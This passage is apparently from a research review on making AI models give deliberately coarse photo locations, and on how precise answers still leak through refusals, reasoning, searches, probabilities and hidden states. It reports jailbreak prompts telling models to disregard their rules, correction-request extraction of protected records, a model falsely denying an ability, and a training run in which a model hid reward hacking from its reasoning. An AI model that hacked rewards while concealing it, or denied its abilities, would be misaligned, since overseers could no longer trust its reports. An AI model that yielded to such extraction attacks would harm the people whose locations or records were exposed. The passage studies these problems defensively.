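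The method worked much less well on DoxBench, a set of photos grouped by privacy risk. Chen and colleagues translated the risk groups into their three levels, rebuilt the vectors from DoxBench photos and tested on 101 others. The share of answers at the correct level rose for all four models, in the best case from 20.8% to 44.0%. But abstention was the correct level for 65 of the 101 photos, so refusing every time would have scored 64%.

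All of these results come from ordinary questions, and much of the protection weakens when someone deliberately presses the model for more.

### Rewarding partial answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest known use of training towards partial answers, in which OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as a safety policy allows. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to intend, and the paper shows how easily this fails. The older model o3 gave full specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same request began "Tell me how to".

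Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a prompt together with the written policy, reasons about the policy and answers. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The rest become training examples, with the policy text removed so that the trained model learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt. The examples teach three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. These correspond closely to naming the exact place, naming only the city, and abstaining.

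The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. One grader scores how helpful a reply is, h, and another how well it complies with the policy, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s.

Suppose graders gave the following invented scores to four replies about the Braga photo.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
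|---|---|---|---|
| The street | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| The district | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| "A city in northern Portugal" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A refusal with an explanation | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The coarse answer gets the highest reward without anyone having written it as an example. But if the safety grader had given the district 0.8 instead of 0.5, the district would have scored 0.64 and beaten it. The training therefore depends on how accurately the grader identifies the right level of detail for each photo, and in Yang and colleagues' test, nine of the 14 models matched the annotators less than 47% of the time when given a plain question. The graders also score each reply separately, so the reward doesn't penalize sixteen yes-or-no answers that are harmless individually but together reveal a street.

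To isolate the effect of the training, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. External reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 showed larger gains over o3, but those models differ in many other ways.

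The failures also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This is good evidence that a reward can teach a large model to leave out detail and still be useful, in a field where much of the danger comes from detail.

Yet GPT-5 already had this training when it over-disclosed on nearly half of the photos in VLM-GeoPrivacy. This is probably because the reward penalizes only what the written policy treats as unsafe, and a casual question about a holiday photo may not have counted as unsafe. OpenAI's prompts did include requests to locate other people or reveal private data, but more than half of the prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing. Training a model to give partial answers about chemistry or biology apparently doesn't teach it to withhold street names unless the policy also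 covers them.

A later paper, *ALTSTEER* (2026), steers hidden states during generation, as Chen and colleagues do, but it keeps the refusal and makes it more explanatory and constructive. It cites an earlier method, SafeSteer, that steers towards safe content suited to each category of harm. For location questions, a better-explained refusal would be more pleasant to read, but it still wouldn't tell the journalist the country.

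### Whether a model can add its own noise

These methods all train the model to answer with a region. The other way to coarsen an answer, random displacement, would require the model to draw a direction and a distance with the right probabilities. Models can do the mathematics well enough. Nearly every model in *DPrivBench* (2026) scored at least 94% on questions about the Laplace mechanism, which adds the one-dimensional version of this noise, but drawing the random numbers is a separate skill.

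*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested whether 11 models could produce random numbers from 15 distributions, including the one-dimensional Laplace distribution. When asked for one number in each of 1,000 separate requests, ten models failed the statistical test for every distribution, and the eleventh passed only for a weighted coin. The models did a little better when asked for all 1,000 numbers in one reply. The best passed for 40% of the distributions and two passed for Laplace, but a photo service needs one displacement per request.

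Zhao and colleagues measured the Laplace error as the average distance a model's numbers would have to move to match the target. For the distribution they used, a program that always answered zero, adding no noise, would have an error of exactly 1. Four of the 11 models did about the same, with errors between 0.95 and 1.1.

In a related test, six models described people whose heights should have varied with a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the actual standard deviations were between 0.9 and 5.6 cm. If a model compressed location noise by the same proportion, a planned mean displacement of 290 m would shrink to between 26 and 162 m, and users would get much weaker protection than the stated ε implies.

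Models also choose some values far more often than others, even when asked to choose at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. When asked to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it chose A in all 200 calls, although it could state the correct percentages when asked to describe the distribution. An asker who discovered which displacement a model used most often could subtract it, as GPS users subtracted the error they all shared.

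Part of the problem comes from the training that makes models follow instructions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 models before and after such training, and all 15 made less uniform choices afterward. Jang and colleagues followed the OLMo-2 model family through its training stages and found that its sampling got worse at each one. Training a model to obey a coarsening rule may therefore also make it a poorer source of noise.

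Training can also make models better at matching a stated distribution. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models on prompts that asked for a number from a stated distribution. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four on types of distribution that the models had not trained on, though some models became worse at arithmetic.

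This would help a quiz generator, but geo-indistinguishability requires more because it limits how much the probability of every possible report can differ between nearby locations. If a model sometimes reports a certain point for one house but never for the house next door, that report reveals which house it was, even if the noise looks good on average. A sample of a thousand replies can't rule this out.

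Models do better when the randomness comes from outside the model. Gu, De and colleagues (2026, *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*) put a random number between 0 and 1 into the prompt and asked for a value from a stated distribution. Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters converted the number well enough to pass statistical tests for a bell curve. But a program that supplies the random number could just as easily move the point itself, which would avoid the risk of the model making an arithmetic error.

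A model that runs code to generate random noise can still produce the same noise every time. When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a code tool, the models called a standard random function, but it kept returning the same values, apparently because the tool restarted from the same internal state each time. If those values were used as location noise, every photo would get the same offset. Telling the models to set a new starting value helped, although Gemini 2.5 didn't always do so.

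### Wording a coarse answer honestly

A coarse answer can be true about the place and still mislead about the model. Consider three ways to reply about the Braga photo when the model could have named the street:

- "This is a city in northern Portugal."
- "I can't tell more than that it's a city in northern Portugal."
- "I'm only giving the region, because this looks like a residential street."

The first answer is true, but someone who asked where the photo was taken may reasonably assume that it is the model's best guess. The second is false. Users learn that there is more to find only from the third, and those with a good reason can then look elsewhere.

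Anthropic and OpenAI both favour openness. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company asks for help that is substantial but never deceptive. A reply that is weakened without the user being told fits this badly, because the user believes they have received full help. OpenAI's helpfulness score, as described by Yuan and colleagues, rewards "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", so a model can earn reward by saying that it is holding something back. By either standard, the third reply is the best of the three, and a false street address is worse than any of them.

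Training can accidentally teach a model to deny an ability it has. In examples published by Anthropic, a model drew a puppy out of text characters, but when asked for "a demonic half-starved zombie puppy", it claimed it had no ability to draw such pictures instead of declining the request. Fine-tuning on coarse answers could teach the same habit if the example answers imply that nobody could infer a location more precisely than the city.

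The usual scores wouldn't reveal false statements about what the model can do. Chen and colleagues gave their judge only the text of each reply, without the photo or the true location, and used it to record how precise the reply was. A reply that named the wrong city counted as a correct city-level answer, and an invented street counted as an exact one. A method that pushes hidden states towards more detail could produce invented streets, since the push works whether or not the model has more detail to give. Yang and colleagues measured the distance to the true location, which catches false places but not false statements about the model's abilities.

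Being open about a coarse answer can also leak information. If a model says "I'm only giving the region" when it could name the street, and "I can't tell" when it couldn't, the wording reveals which photos are worth more effort. Giving a reason, such as "this looks like a residential street", can reveal something about the photo's setting. A standard sentence avoids both problems: "For photos like this, I name the region at most." It is true whether or not the model could have said more, and it lets the user know that a limit exists. It works only if the model uses it for every photo of that kind, including those it can't place more precisely.

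## How a coarse answer can still reveal the precise one

A standard sentence such as "For photos like this, I name the region at most" keeps a reply's wording from revealing the exact location. But an asker may also see how the level of detail varies between photos, which clues the model mentions, what it searches for, and sometimes its written reasoning or internal numbers. Any of these can help narrow down where in the region the photo was taken.

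### When the level of detail depends on the place

Suppose a developer lets a model name the street for most photos of Braga, but has it say only "Braga" for photos taken near a women's shelter. Of the city's 1,500 residential streets (the invented figure used earlier), 20 fall under the exception. An asker who knows about the exception and gets the reply "Braga" can rule out the other 1,480 streets, which makes the people it should protect easier to find. Each remaining street has a 5% chance of being the right one, compared with 0.07% if the model had said "Braga" for every photo of the city.

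Someone who asks once may not know the exception exists. A persistent user can discover it, and locate the shelters, by submitting a Street View image of every street and noting which replies leave out the street name.

People who publish tables of personal records have the same problem. Wong, Fu and colleagues (2007), in *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing*, named the attack after the publisher's wish to remove as little detail as possible. In their example, a publisher wants to release seven patients' records so that HIV cases never make up more than half of any group of patients who look alike. Two patients, Andre and Kim, were born in November 1930 and the other five in December 1930. Two of the seven have HIV. The publisher merges the groups and gives everyone's birth date as "November or December 1930". An attacker who knows the birth dates from a voter list can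 reason as follows:

1. The December group can't have broken the rule, because even two HIV cases among five people are less than half.
2. The publisher merges groups only when one of them breaks the rule, so the November group must have broken it.
3. A group of two breaks the rule only if both people have HIV, so Andre and Kim both have it.

The published table seems to give each patient a two-in-seven chance of having HIV. But because the publisher merged the groups, a reader can infer with certainty that two particular patients have it.

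Wong and colleagues' remedy starts by grouping people without looking at their diagnoses, so that the grouping can't reveal who is ill. This works when the publisher blurs one thing, such as a birth date, to protect another, such as a diagnosis, but a model that blurs a location is trying to protect the location itself.

*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) showed that minimality leaks information in this case too. Cohen considered methods that replace values with more general ones from a fixed hierarchy, such as city, country and continent, until every record matches at least k − 1 others. A method is minimal if it makes no record more general than this matching requires. A downcoding attack partly reverses the process, recovering hidden detail from the published table alone. In Cohen's smallest example, k is 2.

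| Person | True values | Published values | What an attacker can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old, rich | hidden, hidden | One of persons 1 and 2 is old and the other isn't; one is rich and the other isn't |
| 2 | not old, not rich | hidden, hidden | Same as for person 1 |
| 3 | old, not rich | hidden, not rich | One of persons 3 and 4 is old and the other isn't |
| 4 | not old, not rich | hidden, not rich | Same as for person 3 |

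If persons 3 and 4 had both been old, the publisher could have printed "old" for both, and each record would still have had a match. A minimal method hides values only when necessary, so the two must differ in age. The same reasoning shows that persons 1 and 2 differ in both age and wealth. The attacker still can't tell whether the rich person in the first pair is also the old one, but can work out everything else about the hidden values.

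A model could leak information in the same way if a developer told it to name the smallest place that contains the locations of all the photos in an album. For two photos, the reply "Braga" would reveal that they were taken in different districts of Braga, because otherwise the model would have named the district.

In a larger example of Cohen's, the published ranges expose one unusual person in a group of ten. Nine people have values within a narrow central range on every attribute, while the tenth person's values fall outside it about half the time. The method can publish the narrow range for all ten people when the tenth person's value is inside it, but otherwise has to publish a much wider one. The width of each published range therefore reveals whether the tenth person is unusual on that attribute.

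Cohen proved that for every k there are data on which any minimal method of this kind almost certainly lets an attacker infer more precise values for at least three-eighths of the attributes in a fixed share of the records. However, Cohen designed the data for the proof, and they need many attributes per record, whereas a location reply has only a few levels. Cohen also left tests on real anonymization software for later and knew of no free package that guarantees minimality. The proof is better evidence that a rule can leak than of how much a photo service would leak in practice.

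### Choosing the level without the hidden value

A database that refuses questions when an answer would reveal too much can still leak the secret through the refusal. Shmatikov's lecture *Query Auditing* gives an example with three secret numbers. Someone asks for their sum and learns that it is 15, then asks for the largest and is refused. An answer of 7 would not reveal any particular number. Only an answer of 5 would, because all three numbers would then have to be 5. The person can therefore infer all three numbers from the refusal.

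In 2005, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing. The auditor, the program that decides whether to answer, may use the questions and its earlier answers but not the secret data. Anyone who has seen the conversation could then make the same decision, so the decision can't tell them anything new. In the example, the auditor would refuse to give the largest number whatever it was, because one of the possible answers would be too revealing. The drawback is that it would also refuse in the many cases where the answer would have been harmless.

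For locations, a developer can follow this principle by working from larger regions to smaller ones. For each region, the developer decides whether the model may name a smaller area within it, and applies that decision to every photo from the region. The model could name districts in Porto but only the city in Braga, because the reply names the city either way. To protect people near the shelters, the model would have to withhold street names throughout Braga, including those of the 1,480 streets that are nowhere near a shelter.

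The level of detail can still depend on what a photo shows. An asker who has the photo can already see that it contains a child or a protest, so a rule based on such things reveals nothing new about the place. A rule leaks information when it depends on something the asker can't see, for example that an ordinary wall belongs to a shelter. Keeping these two kinds of information apart may be difficult inside one model, because it recognizes the place and judges how sensitive the photo is from the same hidden states.

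Whether a model answers sometimes depends on the hidden value. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) gave models invented records for three people and a rule against sharing one person's data with another. A logged-in user then asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who didn't. When it didn't refuse for someone without a diagnosis, it usually answered "no". The model checked the diagnosis in its reasoning before it refused; if it had decided from the question alone, it would have refused equally often for both groups. For an asker who initially thought a diagnosis was as likely as not, a refusal would raise the probability from 50% to 75%.

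### Reasons and corrections

A model can choose the right level and then give the place away in its explanation. Suppose it replies, "This is Lisbon, judging by the yellow tram and the street sign ending in '-ça'." If the city has 3,000 streets, trams run on 90 of them and three of those have names that end that way, the explanation has narrowed 3,000 streets to three. (These figures are invented.)

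Explaining the clues helps a casual asker most. The tram and the sign were already in the photo, but the asker may not have noticed the sign or known that it mattered. An expert would have found both clues without help. Explanations reveal more when the asker doesn't have the original material, for example when a recruiter's software gives an applicant's age only as a band but adds that the applicant "mentions finishing school the summer of the 2006 World Cup".

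Like a coarse reply, a clue is safe to give if it is equally likely everywhere in the region. A model that answers "a city in northern Portugal" can safely cite Portuguese-language signs as a reason, but mentioning a tram livery that only one city uses would reveal the city.

Corrections can reveal even more than explanations. Otroshi Shahreza compared direct requests for someone's data with requests to correct a wrong value, such as a made-up social security number. The smaller version of Apertus, an open-weight Swiss model, revealed protected data in 26% of direct requests and 96% of correction requests. For the larger version, the rates were 4% and 95%. Gemma 4 almost never revealed protected data in response to correction requests. With a photo, the equivalent would be a user suggesting a street and the model replying that the real one is two blocks further south.

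Short answers can also get past a filter that searches replies for names and numbers, because a reply like "yes" contains neither. Gemma 4 31B correctly told the user whether the other person was older in 96% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 81%.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. A model asked about the Braga photo might name the street in its reasoning, remind itself to give only the region, and then reply "a city in northern Portugal". Anyone who can read the reasoning can learn the street's name, including people who run an open-weight model themselves and staff with access to a service's logs. Many commercial services show users only a summary of the reasoning.

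In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how much private data appears in models' reasoning. They gave models invented profiles with 26 details each, such as name, age and health conditions, and asked whether to share a detail for a task such as booking a restaurant. They told the models to write a placeholder in their reasoning instead of the real value. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of cases or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning texts contained private data.

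Green and colleagues examined 100 of these leaks by hand and found that in about three-quarters, the model had simply written the detail in its reasoning, for example "The user's age is 34", before deciding whether to share it. Similarly, a question about a place may lead the model to write the place's name in its reasoning.

On average, models continued reasoning in the final answer 5.6% of the time, and one model did so 26.4% of the time. In 24.7% of cases, asking a model to repeat everything in its context from a typical opening such as "Okay," revealed at least one detail that a similar request for the model's instructions had not.

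Green and colleagues increased the length of three models' reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens. The models' answers became about 10 percentage points more private, but the share of reasoning texts containing private data rose by about 12 points. A developer who scored only the final answers would count the longer reasoning as an improvement.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have the same weakness. Otroshi Shahreza found that protected data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model. Qwen3 8B leaked data in 55% of its answers with reasoning off and 42% with it on, but the second figure rises to 65% when leaks in the reasoning are counted. Olmo 3.1 32B Think exposed records in half of its replies, nearly always in the reasoning, while Gemma 4 31B did so in only 3%.

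*Loose Lips* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations between AI agents. Reasoning versions of Qwen models revealed more private information than versions without reasoning. Both 4-billion-parameter versions were among the worst, though, so reasoning is not the only cause.

### Keeping the place out of the reasoning

The simplest fix is to tell the model not to write private data in its reasoning, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) found that such instructions worked best on the most capable models, while weaker ones needed fine-tuning. In their tests, both approaches greatly reduced leaks with little loss of usefulness. Otroshi Shahreza added a similar instruction and found no significant reduction in leaks for any model. The two studies used different models and data, so developers would have to test the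 instruction on their own model.

*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) treats the leaks as a failure to follow instructions. Its training examples include instructions about how to reason but nothing about privacy, because privacy examples might teach a model to avoid only the kinds of leak they contain. If this approach works for location, a developer could state once how precise the model may be, and that limit would apply to both its reasoning and its reply.

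Another option is to filter the reasoning afterwards. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared several filters, from fixed rules to a second language model acting as a judge, and found that none worked best for every model. Green and colleagues instead replaced private details in the reasoning with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. This made answers more private by 3 points on average but less useful by 8. Two models became no more private, because they took the details from the original prompt again. Similarly, a model answering questions about a photo could recover a street name deleted from its reasoning, because it still has the photo.

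A model trained to leave things out of its reasoning may also keep misbehaving without mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure directly on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure is the likely cause.

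Google studied shortcuts, not locations, so this warning is only by analogy. If a developer penalizes street names in the reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing them but still use the street to choose its words. A user who reads the reasoning would then learn less, as the developer intended, but the developer would also lose the easiest way to notice that the model still works out the street.

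Hiding the reasoning from users doesn't fully solve the problem either. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that reasoning reconstructed from answers and short summaries overlaps heavily with the original. The tests covered subjects such as mathematics and programming, where the answer largely determines the steps. A coarse answer such as "Braga" fits many different streets, so the reasoning behind it should be much harder to reconstruct, unless the summary mentions the clues.

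### Searches, sources and waiting time

A model that can use tools may reveal its guess before it replies. To check its guess about the Braga photo, it might search for the name of a bakery on a particular street, or request a map centred on coordinates with four decimal places, which specify latitude to within about 11 m. Users can see these requests if the service displays them. The search company and the owners of the websites the model visits receive them either way.

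A link can also reveal the precise answer. If ChatGPT had said only that The Paper's seaside photo showed "the coast of Chile" but linked to the government decree that mentioned the pier, the user could have looked up the pier. The model could leave out the link, but then a journalist would have no way to verify the answer.

The time a model takes to reply can also reveal information. Wong and colleagues compare their attack with timing attacks on encryption, in which an attacker measures how long a computer takes to respond. In 2003, researchers used this method to recover a web server's private key within hours. If a model ran one search for most photos but ten for photos taken near a sensitive place, someone who asked repeatedly could tell which photos were which by timing the replies. The strict remedy in cryptography is to make every response take as long as the slowest one, which would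 make a chatbot annoyingly slow.

### Probabilities behind the words

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. Some programming interfaces return the highest of these probabilities, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them all. Suppose a model has been trained to answer "northern Portugal", but where the place name begins, it still gives "Braga" a probability of 0.1% and "Porto" 0.01%. Someone who can see these probabilities learns from a single request that the model gives Braga ten times the probability of Porto, while someone who sees only the replies would need about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing "Braga" at least once.

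Training on coarse answers makes precise ones less probable, but it may leave their ranking unchanged. An asker with a list of candidate streets can ask about each one, receive the same refusal every time, and still compare how much probability the model gave to "Yes" as its first word. The street with the highest probability is the model's best guess.

Some interfaces also let the user set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature T, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the original ratio raised to the power 1/T. If "northern" is 900 times as likely as "Braga" at a temperature of 1, it is only 30 times as likely at a temperature of 2. Many irrelevant words become more likely too, so the asker gets more nonsense along with the leaks. Temperatures near zero make the model choose its top token almost every time, which hides rare leaks from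 anyone who sees only the text.

As described earlier, someone who can't see a model's probabilities can estimate them by counting replies. Counting also works when the hidden value affects how much detail the model gives. Suppose a model refuses 75% of the time when a photo comes from near a shelter and 25% of the time otherwise, deciding independently for each request. Each refusal then triples the odds of a shelter, and each answer divides them by three. Eight refusals and two answers multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729. Otroshi Shahreza's 75% and 25% would not compound in this way, because those models ran at temperature zero, so repeating a question should bring the same reply.

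### Reading the place from hidden states

An asker who has the model's weights can look for the location in its hidden states, even if the model never writes it. The usual tool is a linear probe, the kind of formula that Chen and colleagues fitted to hidden states to find the appropriate level of detail. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes in 2023, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, to read coordinates from the Llama 2 language models. They gave the models the names of places and recorded the hidden state h at the end of each name. They then fitted the formula

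estimated coordinates = W·h + b,

choosing the numbers in W and b so that the estimates came as close as possible to the true latitudes and longitudes. A penalty on large values in W kept the formula from simply memorizing the examples.

The probe on the largest model explained roughly nine-tenths of the variation in coordinates for places around the world left out of the fitting. The typical error was still about a third of the original spread (the square root of one-tenth), which is hundreds of kilometres or more for places scattered across the globe. The probes did much worse within New York City. These models also read place names, which is easier than recognizing an unnamed street in a photo.

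To find where a photo was taken, an asker would run a vision-language model on a few thousand photos with known locations, fit a probe that predicts location from the model's hidden states, and apply it to the new photo. A probe that chooses from a list of candidate streets may work better than one that estimates coordinates.

A probe can succeed even if the model had not worked out the location. With enough examples, the probe itself may learn that certain roofs or trees are common in certain places, using hidden states that only describe the picture. Researchers can check for this by fitting a second probe to a simpler image program's description of the same photos. Only what the first probe gets right and the second gets wrong is evidence of the model's own geographical knowledge.

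Most attackers don't need a probe, because anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to answer precisely. Probes are more useful to developers, who can use them to check what the coarse-answer training changed. If a probe can identify the street as accurately after training as before, the training has changed the model's answers but not its ability to infer the street.

### A test for leaked precision

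The various leaks have a common measure, which is how much better someone can guess the precise place from everything they see than from the coarse label alone. A developer could measure this in four steps:

1. Collect photos with known locations and record the full transcript for each, including the reply, any reasoning or searches the asker could see, and any probabilities the interface returns.
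2. Train one program to predict the precise place from the coarse label alone, such as "Braga".
3. Train a second program to predict it from the label and the full transcript.
4. Compare the two on photos that neither has seen before. If the second does better, the transcript has leaked precision.

Suppose the label-only program gives the true street an average probability of 1 in 1,500, and the other program gives it 1 in 375. The transcripts have made the true street four times as probable, which is a leak of two bits. In general, the leak in bits is the average of

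log₂ P(true place | label and transcript) − log₂ P(true place | label).

With ideal predictors, this average is the conditional mutual information. It is zero only when the transcript reveals nothing about the precise answer beyond what the label reveals. Repeating step 3 without the reasoning, and then without the searches, would show where the leak comes from.

If the asker has the photo, both programs should have it too, or the test will count every description of the photo as a leak. But if both programs are expert geolocators, neither will need the transcript to locate the photo, and the test will miss explanations that would help an ordinary person. It makes sense to run the test once with programs about as skilled as a casual user and once with strong ones. To represent a persistent asker, the second program should get many transcripts about the same photo.

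An average can also hide rare failures. If one transcript in 50 names the street and the rest reveal nothing, each failure leaks about 10.6 bits but the average is only 0.2 bits, so the worst cases need separate attention. A result of zero doesn't prove safety either, since a better predictor might detect a leak that this one missed.

Otroshi Shahreza ran a similar test on text records. Models received each question, such as one about the age difference between two people, twice, once with the original record and once with a version in which one field had been changed to alter the correct answer. A model that guesses may be right about one version but will seldom be right about both. Without reasoning, most models answered 56% to 88% of the questions but got both versions right in only 2% to 26% of pairs, so many of their answers revealed little. With reasoning on, they got both right more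 often. Green and colleagues used similar logic when they compared reasoning with instructions, counting only the details that the reasoning added.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test on a model that coarsens locations. Chen and colleagues score only the stated precision of a reply, so their method would miss a leak through clues or through the choice of level. A small version of the test would take little work. VLM-GeoPrivacy has about 240 photos for which the annotators wanted only a country or city revealed. For each photo, a tester could give a person or another model the transcript and ten possible streets in the right city, then ask which one is correct. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so a score of 15% across 240 photos would be hard to explain by chance.

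## Whether coarsening holds under adversarial prompting

An asker who gets the reply "a city in northern Portugal" can simply press for more. Yang and colleagues tested nine models under this kind of pressure, with three ways of asking about the VLM-GeoPrivacy photos:

- A plain question asked where the photo was taken and invited the model to choose a suitable level of detail.
- A series of narrowing questions asked for something more specific whenever a reply was coarse.
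- A malicious prompt told the model to disregard its rules and placed part of the request in a second image.

In the table, "failed to abstain" is the share of photos for which the annotators wanted no location given but the model gave at least the country. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Over-disclosed: plain | Narrowing | Malicious | Failed to abstain: plain | Narrowing | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
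| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 9.6 | 20.4 | 37.7 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.5 | 51.3 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 88.3 | 99.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.0 | 35.1 | 56.9 | 67.5 | 100 | 99.6 |
| o3 | 38.9 | 60.4 | 10.6 | 72.0 | 99.2 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 56.1 | 60.6 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 49.2 | 58.1 | 81.7 | 92.8 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6 | 47.5 | 60.2 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 100 |
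| GPT-5 | 47.6 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 83.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| o4-mini | 47.6 | 59.9 | 31.6 | 85.0 | 95.3 | 47.9 |

Over-disclosure can't go much above 60% in this test, because the annotators wanted the exact place for the remaining photos. Four models reached that ceiling with the malicious prompt, so they over-disclosed on practically every photo where it was possible. (Llama 4 Maverick's two narrowing figures don't fit together. About 40% of the photos were labelled for abstention, so a model that located all of them should have over-disclosed on at least 40%.)

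GPT-4.1-mini moved furthest towards disclosure, from 29.5% to 60.6%. Yang and colleagues suspect that smaller models abstain more often because they are less confident about the location. If so, GPT-4.1-mini was cautious on the plain question partly because it was uncertain, and demanding an answer was enough to remove that caution.

o3 moved the most in the other direction, disclosing much less when the prompt looked like an attack. Among photos whose photographer had not meant to share the location, it gave the exact place for 34.7% after the plain question, 16.8% after the malicious prompt and 97.2% after the polite narrowing questions. It seems to have reacted more to signs of bad intent in the request than to the sensitivity of the photo.

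Coarsening's vulnerability to narrowing questions is a serious weakness because people can ask them without bad intent. A journalist who is told "Portugal" might ask which city, then which part of the city, and may not know that a person in the background would object. Screening out hostile users would not prevent this.

With the malicious prompt, GPT-5 gave an exact place for nearly every photo, but most of the additional street-level answers were wrong. The share of answers within a kilometre of the truth rose only from 28.7% with the plain question to 31.8%. The share within 25 km rose more, from 43.2% to 53.0%, so the malicious prompt produced a roughly correct city for about another tenth of the photos.

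The comparison has other limits. The plain question invited the model to choose a suitable level of detail and the later narrowing questions did not, so part of the change may come from losing that reminder. Results for the plain question also vary between runs. Over three repeats, o3 over-disclosed on an average of 46.1% of photos, compared with 38.9% in the table. Yang and colleagues tried only one malicious method, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

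### Why a trained rule gives way

None of those nine models had been trained specifically to give coarse locations. Chen and colleagues put similar pressure on models that had, including the ones they fine-tuned on coarse answers and the ones they steered through their hidden states. The narrowing series had at most four requests, each sent with the same photo and no conversation history, so any effect came from the wording alone. The table gives over-disclosure percentages on the 243 test photos, where the ceiling is again about 60.5%.

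| Model | Method | Plain | Narrowing | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 43.6 | 53.5 | 59.3 |
| | Fine-tuning | 13.2 | 35.8 | 54.7 |
| | Steering | 30.7 | 39.9 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | None | 40.7 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| | Fine-tuning | 12.3 | 23.0 | 7.1 |
| | Steering | 28.0 | 32.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 23.0 | 30.9 | 47.3 |
| | Fine-tuning | 19.3 | 32.9 | 46.5 |
| | Steering | 16.9 | 56.4 | 55.0 |

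Fine-tuning lowered Qwen3.5-4B's over-disclosure by 30 points for the plain question, 18 for the narrowing questions and fewer than 5 for the malicious prompt. Fine-tuned Llama resisted the malicious prompt much better, but it under-disclosed on 49.5% of photos, so it mostly stopped giving locations. InstructBLIP, which had also done poorly with the policy prompt, became less precise under adversarial prompting even without protection.

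Fine-tuning a model on coarse answers makes it more likely to give them in response to requests like those in the training examples. Chen and colleagues' examples all answered one standard prompt, so they didn't show the model how to respond to other wordings. The model can still work out the street, and it may answer in full, as it did before fine-tuning, if a request differs enough from that prompt.

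When asked narrowing questions, the steered Qwen2.5-VL-3B over-disclosed nearly twice as often as the unprotected model. Chen and colleagues had fitted the router to the standard wording, and a new wording shifts the hidden state it depends on. The router then probably chose "exact place" for many sensitive photos. That choice makes the program push the model towards more detail, so this mistake is worse than no intervention.

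Chen and colleagues then refitted the router on six prompt wordings, including the hostile ones. For Qwen3.5-4B, over-disclosure fell from 39.9% to 20.7% with narrowing questions and from 60.5% to 44.9% with the malicious prompt, but under-disclosure with narrowing questions rose from 5.3% to 32.2%. Llama hardly changed, and InstructBLIP got worse at the plain question. The test used new photos but the same wordings as the fitting, so the improvement may not extend to attacks the developer hasn't seen.

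### Bounding what the asker can infer

Adding each new attack to the training set can't cover every way of asking. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that resistance to hostile prompts is the wrong goal. They distinguish a security adversary, who tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who tries to learn a forbidden fact from anything the model says. The safeguard fails if someone can work out a street from sixteen yes-or-no answers, even if the model never breaks its rule.

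To measure this success, they compare the asker's belief in the forbidden answer before and after the conversation:

leakage = P(answer after) × log₂ [P(answer after) ÷ P(answer before)].

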